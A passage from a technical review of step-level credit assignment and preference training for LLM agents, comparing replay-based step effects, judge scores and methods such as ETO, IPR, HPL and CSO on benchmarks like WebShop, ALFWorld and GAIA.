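| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

Agreement was better within a single run. The four steps of each run form six pairs, or 258 pairs across all runs. In 108 of these, the two steps tied in at least one replay. In the other 150, the replays agreed on the order of the two steps in 103 pairs and disagreed in 47.

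### Comparing scores with replay

Zhang also compared replay with two kinds of step score. In one, a 72-billion-parameter judge model rated each step −1, 0 or 1. The other, called implicit credit, depends on how likely the agent finds its own action after being told how the run ended. (The DPO-style log-ratios that iStar uses are a different kind of score, and Zhang did not test them.)

Within runs, the judge's scores had a median rank correlation of 0.114 with replay. This is weak, but randomly reshuffling the scores rarely produced a correlation as strong. Implicit credit had a median of 0.019, which was not distinguishable from zero.

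The 0.114 may underestimate the judge. That comparison used an older replay with only three continuations per action, and on the 172 steps, the older replay's effect estimates had a rank correlation of 0.063 with those from the later, larger replay. Even perfectly accurate step scores would agree poorly with a reference this noisy. Against the larger replay, the judge's median was 0.775, but Zhang could calculate it for only 13 of the 43 runs, and the interval was 0 to 0.775.

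A judge and a replay can also disagree when both are right, as with a mistake that the agent almost always repairs.

### Choosing where to change the action

Zhang then tested whether scores help rescue failed runs, using a score to select one of the four steps in each of 30 failures. The first replay was used to find the alternative that had succeeded most often at that step, and the second to measure how well that alternative worked.

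| Rule for choosing the step | Success repeating the original action | Success with the alternative | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.8% | 6.9% | 3.1 |
| Agent's least confident action | 1.7% | 10.2% | 8.5 |
| Lowest implicit credit | 1.7% | 10.2% | 8.5 |
| Lowest judge score | 5.4% | 10.4% | 5.0 |

Confidence and implicit credit selected the same step in 23 of the 30 runs, so their matching results are not independent evidence. Their gain of 8.54 points has an interval of 0.6 to 20.6, which is good evidence that changing the action at the steps they selected helps.

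It doesn't show that the scores found better steps, because changing the action at random steps also helped. The relevant comparison is between 10.2% and 6.9%, a difference of 3.33 points with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. The 8.54-point gain can also be divided into three parts:

- 2.34 points came from higher success at the selected steps than at an average step.
- 3.75 points were the usual gain from changing the action at an average step.
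- 2.45 points came from the original action doing unusually badly at the selected steps.

The 3.33-point difference is inconclusive because the data are compatible with both no advantage and a large one. Zhang estimated that a study of 30 runs would detect a true 5-point advantage only about 46% of the time, while a study of 80 runs would detect it about 92% of the time. So a developer can't conclude from this result that random selection works as well as scores.

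### Replacing steps in coding agents

He et al. ran a similar test on coding agents that had to find the files relevant to a bug report. They replayed 1,901 continuations from 190 points in 38 tasks. About 10 of the 190 step effects were statistically significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

After adjusting for average performance, the task explained 64% of the variation in how much replay outcomes differed, compared with about 20% in shuffled data. A step's position in the run explained very little. A developer who wants to know where an agent is unreliable may therefore learn more by comparing tasks than by comparing steps.

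He and colleagues describe the result as a limit on what they could practically measure, and do not claim that individual steps have no effect. They usually had eight continuations from each point, which is too few to detect moderate effects.

### Another model's opinion as the reference

Shah, Zhang, and He and colleagues all used replay as their reference. Many other tests compare a score with a label that a person or model assigned after reading the run. Shah reports that the best judge on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of this kind, named the labelled failing step only about 14% of the time. Newer judges do better. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 named the labelled step in 45% of failed runs, and later models still missed it about half the time.

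In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also rely on opinion to test credit placement. Their agent diagnoses errors in its own runs, and training penalizes the steps the agent cites. To check whether the penalties fell on the right steps, they had a separate model, Qwen3.8-Max, read 300 failed runs and mark the earliest step in each whose correction would most likely have led to success. They then ranked each run's steps by penalty size and recorded the marked step's rank.

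The measure is the *mean reciprocal rank*, which counts 1 when the marked step has the largest penalty, 1/2 when it has the second largest, and so on. FAULT scored 0.494. GiGPO, which compares actions taken in matching states, scored 0.303, and a random order scored 0.266. FAULT gave the marked step the largest penalty in 82 runs, and GiGPO did so in 21.

FAULT agrees with the judge much more often than GiGPO does. But Zhu and colleagues didn't replay the runs with the marked steps corrected, so the test doesn't show that those steps caused the failures. The agent and the judge both read completed runs, and they could share mistaken ideas about what went wrong.

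He and colleagues found one such shared bias. They asked a judge model to find the decisive step in each of 70 runs, once with the later steps visible and once with them hidden. The judge chose a later step in 59 of the runs when it could see the later steps. Across all 70 runs, its choice moved later by an average of 54% of the run's length. Two other judge models had the same tendency. Two judges that both see the whole run may therefore agree on a step that is too late.

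*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replay can verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench. Across benchmarks, the share ranges from 0% to 87.4%. Where the share is low, the labelled step is almost always the point where the agent gave up, so a program that always names the last step looks highly accurate.

### Testing a diagnosis by whether it repairs the run

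In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) compared both kinds of reference on the same failures. They collected 62 runs in which an agent handling back-office tasks for an online shop failed in a consistent way. Each of 13 models read the runs and proposed one replacement action per run. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its original action. A model's score was the difference between the two success rates.

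Corrections from the best model, Grok 4.7, raised success by 51.3 points (interval 40 to 63), so individual steps can have large, measurable effects. These failures were easier to study than Zhang's because Canale and Soulis had selected consistent ones and strong models proposed the corrections, whereas Zhang's alternatives came from the 7-billion-parameter agent itself.

Repeating the original action at a randomly chosen step led to success 27.7% of the time. Without this control, a replacement action that made no difference could have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the runs.

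Canale and Soulis then scored the models by how often they chose the same step as most of the others. GPT-6 Astra ranked first by agreement but eighth by repair, and the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.43. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because none of the differences in repair between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

In one of their cases, a run failed because an email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five attempts, compared with one of five when it repeated its original action. Another model changed a refund at step 42, which lowered the number of successes from three in five to none. A test that allows one step of error, as Zhu and colleagues' does, would have counted the step 42 diagnosis as correct.

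### How many pairs may be wrong

Zhang's two replays give a rough idea of how often replay misjudges which of two steps mattered more. Suppose each replay gets the order wrong with probability $e$, independently of the other. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, so

$$2e(1-e) = \frac{47}{150}, \qquad e \approx 0.19$$

About one comparison in five would therefore be wrong, even with 16 continuations per action. If some comparisons are harder than others, the average error rate is higher. Methods that use fewer continuations would probably do worse, since estimates from only five are quite noisy.

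These errors affect the steps at which a developer makes pairs. The developer must also choose the preferred action in each pair, and Zhang's data suggest this is hard too. At 85 of the 120 steps in failed runs, two or more alternatives tied for the most successes. Many probably tied at zero, because even the selected alternatives succeeded only about 8% of the time. A developer who breaks such ties by list order will often choose an action with no evidence in its favour.

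### Why weak scores can still help

Training can tolerate many wrong labels if the errors are random. If 19% of the pairs for the same decision are reversed, about seven pairs are enough for the net push to be twice its random error. If 40% are reversed, it takes about 96. More pairs don't correct the errors of a judge that consistently blames late steps or always rejects the same harmless action.

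A score can also rank the steps of a run badly without misleading the agent. Suppose a score is too high by an amount $b(h)$ that depends on the situation $h$ but not on the action. In a policy gradient, the average effect of this error is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\, b(h)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = b(h)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = 0$$

because the action probabilities always add up to 1. The error also cancels in a step-level pair, since both actions follow the same history. Zhang makes the related point that a score doesn't need to rank steps correctly to be useful in training. A poor ranking matters more when a developer uses it to decide which few steps deserve a pair.

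A weak judge can also be useful for deciding where to run rollouts. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a judge picked a short segment of a successful run that might explain the success. The agent then continued the run eight times from just before the segment and eight times from just after it. Training gave the segment extra credit only if the continuations from after it succeeded more often than those from before it.

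On a search task, 58.5% to 72.4% of the segments chosen by four judges passed this check, compared with 19.5% of random segments. For every judge, training with judge-selected segments led to higher success than training with random ones on all three benchmarks. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the success rates were 98.3% on ALFWorld, 47.9% on WebShop and 47.0% on the search task, compared with 94.0%, 42.4% and 42.8% with random segments. The largest judge did not produce the highest success rate on any of the benchmarks.

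### Why a changed outcome is stronger evidence

CSO keeps a preference pair only if the alternative action leads to success when the run is replayed. This test gives better evidence for the pair than a judge's score alone, which is a prediction that changing the action would help.

But CSO doesn't replay the original action for comparison, so an alternative can succeed without being any better than the original. In Zhang's failed ALFWorld runs, repeating the original action succeeded about 4% of the time. If five alternatives each succeeded at that rate, at least one would succeed at about 19% of steps. With the 27.7% rate that Canale and Soulis measured, the figure would be about 80%, assuming the rate was the same at every step.

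A developer who adds that comparison can keep only the pairs in which the alternative does clearly better. A developer who tries several alternatives should test the best one with a second set of continuations, as in Zhang's study. *CausalFlow* (2026) also looks for replacements that turn a failed run into a success, and keeps those that still succeed when the agent runs again. These replacements could serve as the chosen actions in step-level pairs.

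## Training the methods side by side

Finer labels should reduce the noise in whole-run pairs, but step labels contain errors too and usually cost more to make. To find out which trains better agents, researchers have to try both on the same base model and tasks. At least six papers have done so, and the table gives their main results. "Imitation" refers to the agent after it has learned to copy expert runs. HPL is Hierarchical Preference Learning, the combined method that uses groups of actions.

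| Experiment and base model | Test | Imitation | One label per run | Finer labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO's ablation, Llama-2-7B-Chat | WebShop | 63.1 | ETO 67.4 | Step pairs 8.3, retuned 62.8 |
| IPR's first results, Llama-2-7B | Average over WebShop, InterCode-SQL and ALFWorld | 60.6 | ETO 66.4 | IPR 69.4 |
| HPL, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same three benchmarks | 52.01 | ETO 55.43 | IPR 55.49, HPL 59.44 |
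| HPL, Qwen2.5-7B | Same three benchmarks | 60.93 | ETO 63.47 | IPR 63.82, HPL 67.28 |
| CSO, CK-Pro-8B | GAIA, 103 text questions | 35.9 | ETO 38.9 | Step-DPO 38.9, IPR 44.6, CSO 49.5 |
| CSO, CK-Pro-8B | XBench-DeepSearch, 100 web research tasks | 23.0 | ETO 22.0 | Step-DPO 25.0, IPR 24.0, CSO 29.0 |
| Agentic-DPO, Qwen3.5-2B | τ-bench retail | 18.0 | ETO 28.5 | Agentic-DPO 35.2 |
| Agentic-DPO, Qwen3.5-4B | τ-bench retail | 20.4 | ETO 32.6 | Agentic-DPO 38.5 |
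| Agentic-DPO, Qwen3.5-9B | τ-bench retail | 21.7 | ETO 20.9 | Agentic-DPO 41.4 |
| TGPO, Qwen3-14B | Online-Mind2Web, 300 web tasks | 31.8 | KTO 27.1 | KTO-Tree 34.4, step-level DPO 34.0, TGPO 38.4 |
| TGPO, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | C-WebShop, 50 Chinese shopping tasks | 70.3 | KTO 72.9 | KTO-Tree 77.6, step-level DPO 72.1, TGPO 78.6 |

Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the papers average different scores. Each of the six papers reports the highest score for the method it proposes. ETO scores highest only in its own paper.

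### Step labels from a single attempt

Song and colleagues ran the earliest of these comparisons. To label step $t$, they had the agent follow an expert run $e$ for the first $t-1$ steps and then finish the task by itself, which produced a run $\hat{e}$. The final scores decided which action at step $t$ was better:

$$a_t \succ \hat{a}_t \quad \text{if} \quad r(u,e) > r(u,\hat{e})$$

Here $a_t$ is the expert's action, $\hat{a}_t$ is the agent's, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The loss compared only these two actions, but the label depended on everything the agent did afterwards.

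A label based on one attempt is unreliable. After imitation, the agent fully succeeded on 33% of WebShop's test tasks. If it succeeds at about the same rate from step $t$, an action as good as the expert's will lead to a lower score than a perfect expert run about two-thirds of the time, and will be labeled bad.

With the settings that worked for whole-run pairs, the step-level agent scored 8.3, less than half of the 17.9 the model scored before any training. Song and colleagues suggest that inaccurate labels made training unstable. But the chosen action in most of these pairs is the expert's, so even a wrong label trains the agent to copy an expert. That alone shouldn't make it worse at shopping than it was before training. Likelihood displacement is a plausible additional cause, since two actions from the same point often share much of their wording and the loss had no imitation term.

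They then cut the learning rate to a tenth and raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5. The score recovered to 62.8, almost the same as the agent's starting score, so these cautious settings may have barely changed the agent. Training on both kinds of pair gave 64.3, so adding step pairs removed most of the gain from whole-run pairs.

This ablation is good evidence against step pairs labeled from a single attempt and trained without an imitation term, but it provides little evidence about step pairs with better labels. Xiong and colleagues later checked their rollout labels on WebShop against a hand-written score for each page, and the two agreed on up to 82% of pairs.

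### IPR and its replication

IPR, the method from Xiong and colleagues, combines whole-run pairs, continuation pairs labeled using rollouts, and an imitation term. It beat ETO on every test, by 3.9 points on WebShop, 4.1 on InterCode-SQL, 1.7 on familiar ALFWorld tasks and 2.3 on unfamiliar ones. With three other base models, it led in all six comparisons by 2.3 to 5.8 points.

The main comparison is less controlled than it looks, because Xiong and colleagues probably copied their ETO scores from Song and colleagues instead of training ETO again. The ETO scores in the two papers match to the decimal on WebShop and ALFWorld, although the imitation-trained agents scored differently on WebShop (60.2 for Xiong and colleagues, 63.1 for Song and colleagues). Copying the scores may have favoured ETO, which started from the better agent and had more WebShop training runs.

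The comparison uses each method's best training round, which favoured IPR. IPR's WebShop scores over five rounds were 63.6, 63.7, 68.2, 71.3 and 68.1. The 71.3 is about three points above the rounds on either side, so part of that peak is probably luck. ETO scored 67.4 on WebShop after two rounds and 72.4 on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks after one. After the same numbers of rounds, IPR scored lower, at 63.7 and 68.7.

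The ablation is a better test because it changes one part of the training loss at a time.

| Training | WebShop | InterCode-SQL | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 74.7 |
| Without whole-run pairs | 70.2 | 59.3 | 72.4 |
| Without continuation pairs | 66.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 |
| Without the imitation term | 61.8 | 31.7 | 64.9 |

The two middle rows compare continuation pairs alone with whole-run pairs alone, both with an imitation term. Continuation pairs scored higher by 3.8, 1.3 and 2.2 points. The last difference is three ALFWorld tasks, and the paper doesn't report variation between training runs, but all three results favor continuation pairs. Removing the imitation term lowered scores far more than removing either kind of pair. On InterCode-SQL, the agent then scored well below the 54.9 it had reached after imitation alone. This fits the idea that the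 missing imitation term contributed to the collapse in ETO's ablation.

The same paper shows how much the training algorithm matters. Step-PPO, which uses step rewards in proximal policy optimization (PPO), an online reinforcement learning method, averaged 64.8. That beat PPO with outcome rewards, which averaged 42.0, but not ETO with whole-run pairs. Nearly all of the gap between the two versions of PPO comes from ALFWorld, where PPO with outcome rewards fell far below its starting point. On WebShop, the two scored 64.0 and 64.2.

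Gao and colleagues trained ETO and IPR again as baselines for HPL, using newer models and three random seeds. IPR's lead over ETO almost disappeared. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.35 points, less than the standard error of the difference (about 0.5). With the smaller model, it was 0.06 points, and ETO scored higher on four of the six measures.

One likely reason is that Gao and colleagues collected data only once, whereas IPR's original advantage appeared after several rounds. Their replication is good evidence that adding continuation pairs helps little in one round, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from repeated training.

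HPL's lead over both baselines is much larger than the variation between seeds. With the larger model, about three-quarters of its 3.46-point lead over IPR comes from ALFWorld, where it leads by 9.5 points on familiar tasks and 6.0 on unfamiliar ones. On WebShop and InterCode-SQL, it leads by 1.0 to 1.5 points.

Finer comparisons explain only part of this lead. HPL was only about 1.5 points ahead of IPR without its ordering of groups by difficulty. Of the three preference losses, removing the one that compares groups hurt performance most, so comparing a few actions together seems to have been the most useful in this experiment.

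### Selected steps on GAIA

Li and colleagues compared CSO with ETO, IPR and a method they call Step-DPO, in which a judge model scores every step. This differs from the mathematics method of the same name, which corrects the first error. All the methods started from CK-Pro-8B, an imitation-trained research agent.

With 103 questions, the GAIA percentages correspond to 37 correct answers after imitation, 40 each for ETO and Step-DPO, 46 for IPR and 51 for CSO. CSO therefore leads IPR by five questions. If two equally good agents disagreed on exactly five questions, there would be about a 6% chance that either one was right on all five. The real agents probably disagreed on more, which would make a five-question lead even weaker evidence that CSO is better.

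CSO's 11-question lead over ETO is more convincing, but not conclusive. If the two agents disagreed on 29 questions, a lead that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. CSO also beats ETO by seven tasks on XBench-DeepSearch, which makes a real advantage more likely.

The ranking of the other methods is much less certain. IPR beat ETO by six questions on GAIA but by only two on XBench-DeepSearch, where imitation, ETO, Step-DPO and IPR all scored between 22 and 25. Li and colleagues say they based their results on three independent runs, but nearly every score equals a whole number of questions, which is unlikely for averages of three runs. They also describe their IPR baseline once as matching steps from successful and failed runs and once as using rollout values, so it may not be the method that Xiong and colleagues tested.

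The ablations help explain CSO's gain. Without its outcome check, CSO still scored 43.6%, about five more correct answers than Step-DPO. Both methods used the same judge model, but CSO used it to select a few steps to train on instead of training on all of them.

The number of alternatives had a smaller effect. Accuracy was 46.6% with three per step instead of five, and seven did no better than five. With looser thresholds for the judge's scores, the agent answered one fewer question correctly on each benchmark.

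The choice of expert mattered about as much as the choice of method. On GAIA's 39 easiest questions, the agent trained with CSO answered 24 correctly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert, 22 with Qwen3-235B and 21 with GPT-4.1. The agent trained with ETO answered 20 correctly, and the one trained with IPR answered 22. When both actions in each CSO pair came from the agent itself, it scored 42.7% on the full set, below IPR's score.

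### The figure of 6.5%

Verma's second-hand figure, that whole-run pairs lower success by about 6.5%, matches a result in *TGPO*, but that result can't show the effect of whole-run pairs. On C-WebShop, the TGPO method scored 78.6% and DPO scored 72.1%. Both methods used step-level labels from the tree, so the gap reflects TGPO's process rewards and the way it weights pairs. The gap is also only about three of the 50 tasks.

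A closer test in the paper uses KTO instead of pairs. Ordinary KTO gives every step the label of its run, while KTO-Tree uses labels from the tree. Changing the labels raised success by 7.3 points on Online-Mind2Web, or about 22 tasks, and by 4.7 points on C-WebShop, or two to three tasks. The gain was larger on Online-Mind2Web, where 38.7% of labels in the original runs contradicted each other, than on C-WebShop, where 27.0% did.

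This is useful evidence that run-level labels hurt web agents, but it isn't a pure comparison of coarse and fine outcome labels, because the tree also identifies redundant actions. On Online-Mind2Web, ordinary KTO scored below imitation, but it may not have started from the imitation-trained model. The paper states that DPO and TGPO did, and doesn't mention KTO there.

### Expert actions at every step

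*Agentic-DPO* compares its method with ETO at three model sizes and on four measures, using the same expert runs and three random seeds. Agentic-DPO scored higher in all 12 comparisons. The largest gap, 20.5 points on τ-bench with the 9-billion-parameter model, comes from the experiment where ETO's results varied widely between seeds. The other gaps range from 0.9 to 7.6 points.

Some of this advantage comes from data augmentation (using several formats), which helps even without preference pairs. The table shows results for the 2-billion-parameter model on StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark.

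| Training | Original test | Altered test |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 57.1 | 52.3 |
| Imitation with augmentation | 83.4 | 81.1 |
| ETO | 85.3 | 81.3 |
| Agentic-DPO without augmentation | 88.0 | 76.6 |
| Agentic-DPO without the imitation term | 72.5 | 68.2 |
| Full Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 85.5 |

Without augmentation, Agentic-DPO beat ETO on the original test but did worse when the test changed the tool names, wording or format. Without the imitation term, it did worse than ETO on both versions. If ETO had neither addition, as in its original form, the results suggest that comparing single actions helped on familiar inputs, while augmentation and imitation made the method reliable. Training an ETO agent with both additions would show whether this is right.

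*DPEPO* (2026) adds a comparison with online reinforcement learning. It lists average ALFWorld success rates of 65.3% and 72.3% for ETO at two model sizes, and 72.0% and 77.5% for GRPO. GRPO's labels are just as coarse as ETO's, so finer credit can't explain this gap. It is more likely that GRPO does better because it makes more attempts per task and trains on fresh data from the current agent. The best baseline among online methods that also reward steps reached 91.6%.

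### Unequal budgets and tuning

Two of the papers measure the resources needed to make training data, and they rank ETO in opposite ways. The first column below gives tokens per round, excluding those needed to sample the agent's own runs. The other two columns cover ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Extra tokens per round | Model calls | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|
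| ETO | 212 million | 30,000 | 1 h 7 min |
| Step-DPO, with a judge at every step | 141 million | – | – |
| CSO | 168 million | – | – |
| IPR, step-level part | – | 750,000 | 6 h 13 min |
| HPL with GPT-4o groups, group-level part | – | 221,000 | 3 h 21 min |

The rankings differ because only the token figure for ETO includes new expert runs. Neither table covers all the methods. Li and colleagues leave out IPR, although they criticize it as too expensive for complex tasks.

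HPL's figure also counts only the calls for its groups of actions. HPL trains on continuation pairs made by IPR's procedure too, so its total could approach a million calls if those pairs needed the same rollouts as in IPR.

Xiong and colleagues report a smaller difference in total time on WebShop, where IPR took 5.3 hours and ETO took 2.5. But the 5.3 hours cover three rounds, after which IPR led ETO by only 0.8 points, and IPR needed a fourth round to reach the 3.9-point lead.

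None of these experiments ran ETO with the same budget as the rollout methods. With 750,000 calls instead of 30,000, an ETO agent could have attempted each ALFWorld task about 25 times. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would average 15 successes and 10 failures per task. Developers could then pair many runs on each task and average out some of the noise in a single attempt. A method with finer labels may therefore beat ETO only because its training used more outcomes.

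Tuning is also unequal. Xiong and colleagues searched over learning rates and values of $\beta$ for IPR, but apparently copied ETO's main results. Song and colleagues report only two settings for step pairs. Comparisons between two baselines avoid some of this bias, because researchers have less reason to favour either one. The clearest examples are the HPL experiments, where ETO and IPR nearly tied, and the GAIA results, where IPR led ETO by much more than it did on XBench-DeepSearch.

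### What success rates leave out

Almost all of these results measure success or a score for the final outcome. An agent can therefore score higher by guessing better or repairing its mistakes more often, without becoming more careful. Xiong and colleagues also show that IPR raised the average value of each step, but they estimated those values only from the outcomes of rollouts.

Xiong and colleagues print one example that concerns guessing. Asked for a men's tank top, the ETO agent clicked the first search result, a dress shirt, and bought it in the right colour and size. The IPR agent opened a listing for a tank top. The example is close to run C, but it was selected, and they don't report how often either agent bought the wrong kind of product.

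*TGPO* is the main exception because it counts redundant actions. KTO-Tree reduced them from 2.90 to 2.42 per run on Online-Mind2Web and from 1.40 to 1.08 on C-WebShop. This suggests that finer labels can reduce unnecessary steps, although the tree was designed to find those steps. The count doesn't cover skipped checks or lucky choices.

### A decisive comparison

A decisive experiment would start every method from the same imitation-trained agent, because the starting point can affect the results. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains on the same preference pairs from two starting points. Starting from one shared model gave cheaper agents, while starting from a model already trained on the edited runs preserved more accuracy.

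The methods would also need the same tasks, expert and imitation term, and equal tuning effort. Comparing the arms below would then separate explanations that are confounded in current results.

| Training data and loss | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| Whole-run pairs, one attempt per task | The starting point for the other comparisons |
| Whole-run pairs, with the full rollout budget spent on more attempts | Whether more outcomes can replace finer labels |
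| Pairs from a shared point, with a loss over everything that follows | Whether removing the earlier steps helps |
| The same pairs, with a loss on the next action only | Whether the later steps add noise or useful practice |
| Next-action pairs at random steps | Whether it matters which steps the method selects |
| Next-action pairs labelled by a process judge | Whether evidence beyond the outcome makes the agent more careful |

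The third and fourth arms use identical data and differ only in which tokens count in the loss. The random-step arm is necessary because Zhou and colleagues found that moving credit to random turns worked as well as moving it to turns that made progress.

The test set would have to be much larger than GAIA's 103 text questions. If two agents' outcomes differ on 30% of tasks, it takes about 480 tasks for a true difference of five percentage points to be twice its standard error. Each method would also need several training runs, because results can vary widely between seeds.

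Besides success, the researchers should count unchecked actions, repaired mistakes and recoveries from inserted mistakes. They could also include pairs in which both runs reach the same result. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* trains agents to prefer an edited run to the original run with the same final answer. In all five settings where training remained stable, the agents used far fewer tokens than after ordinary imitation. Training diverged in a sixth setting, even though that setting had the most pairs (4,446).
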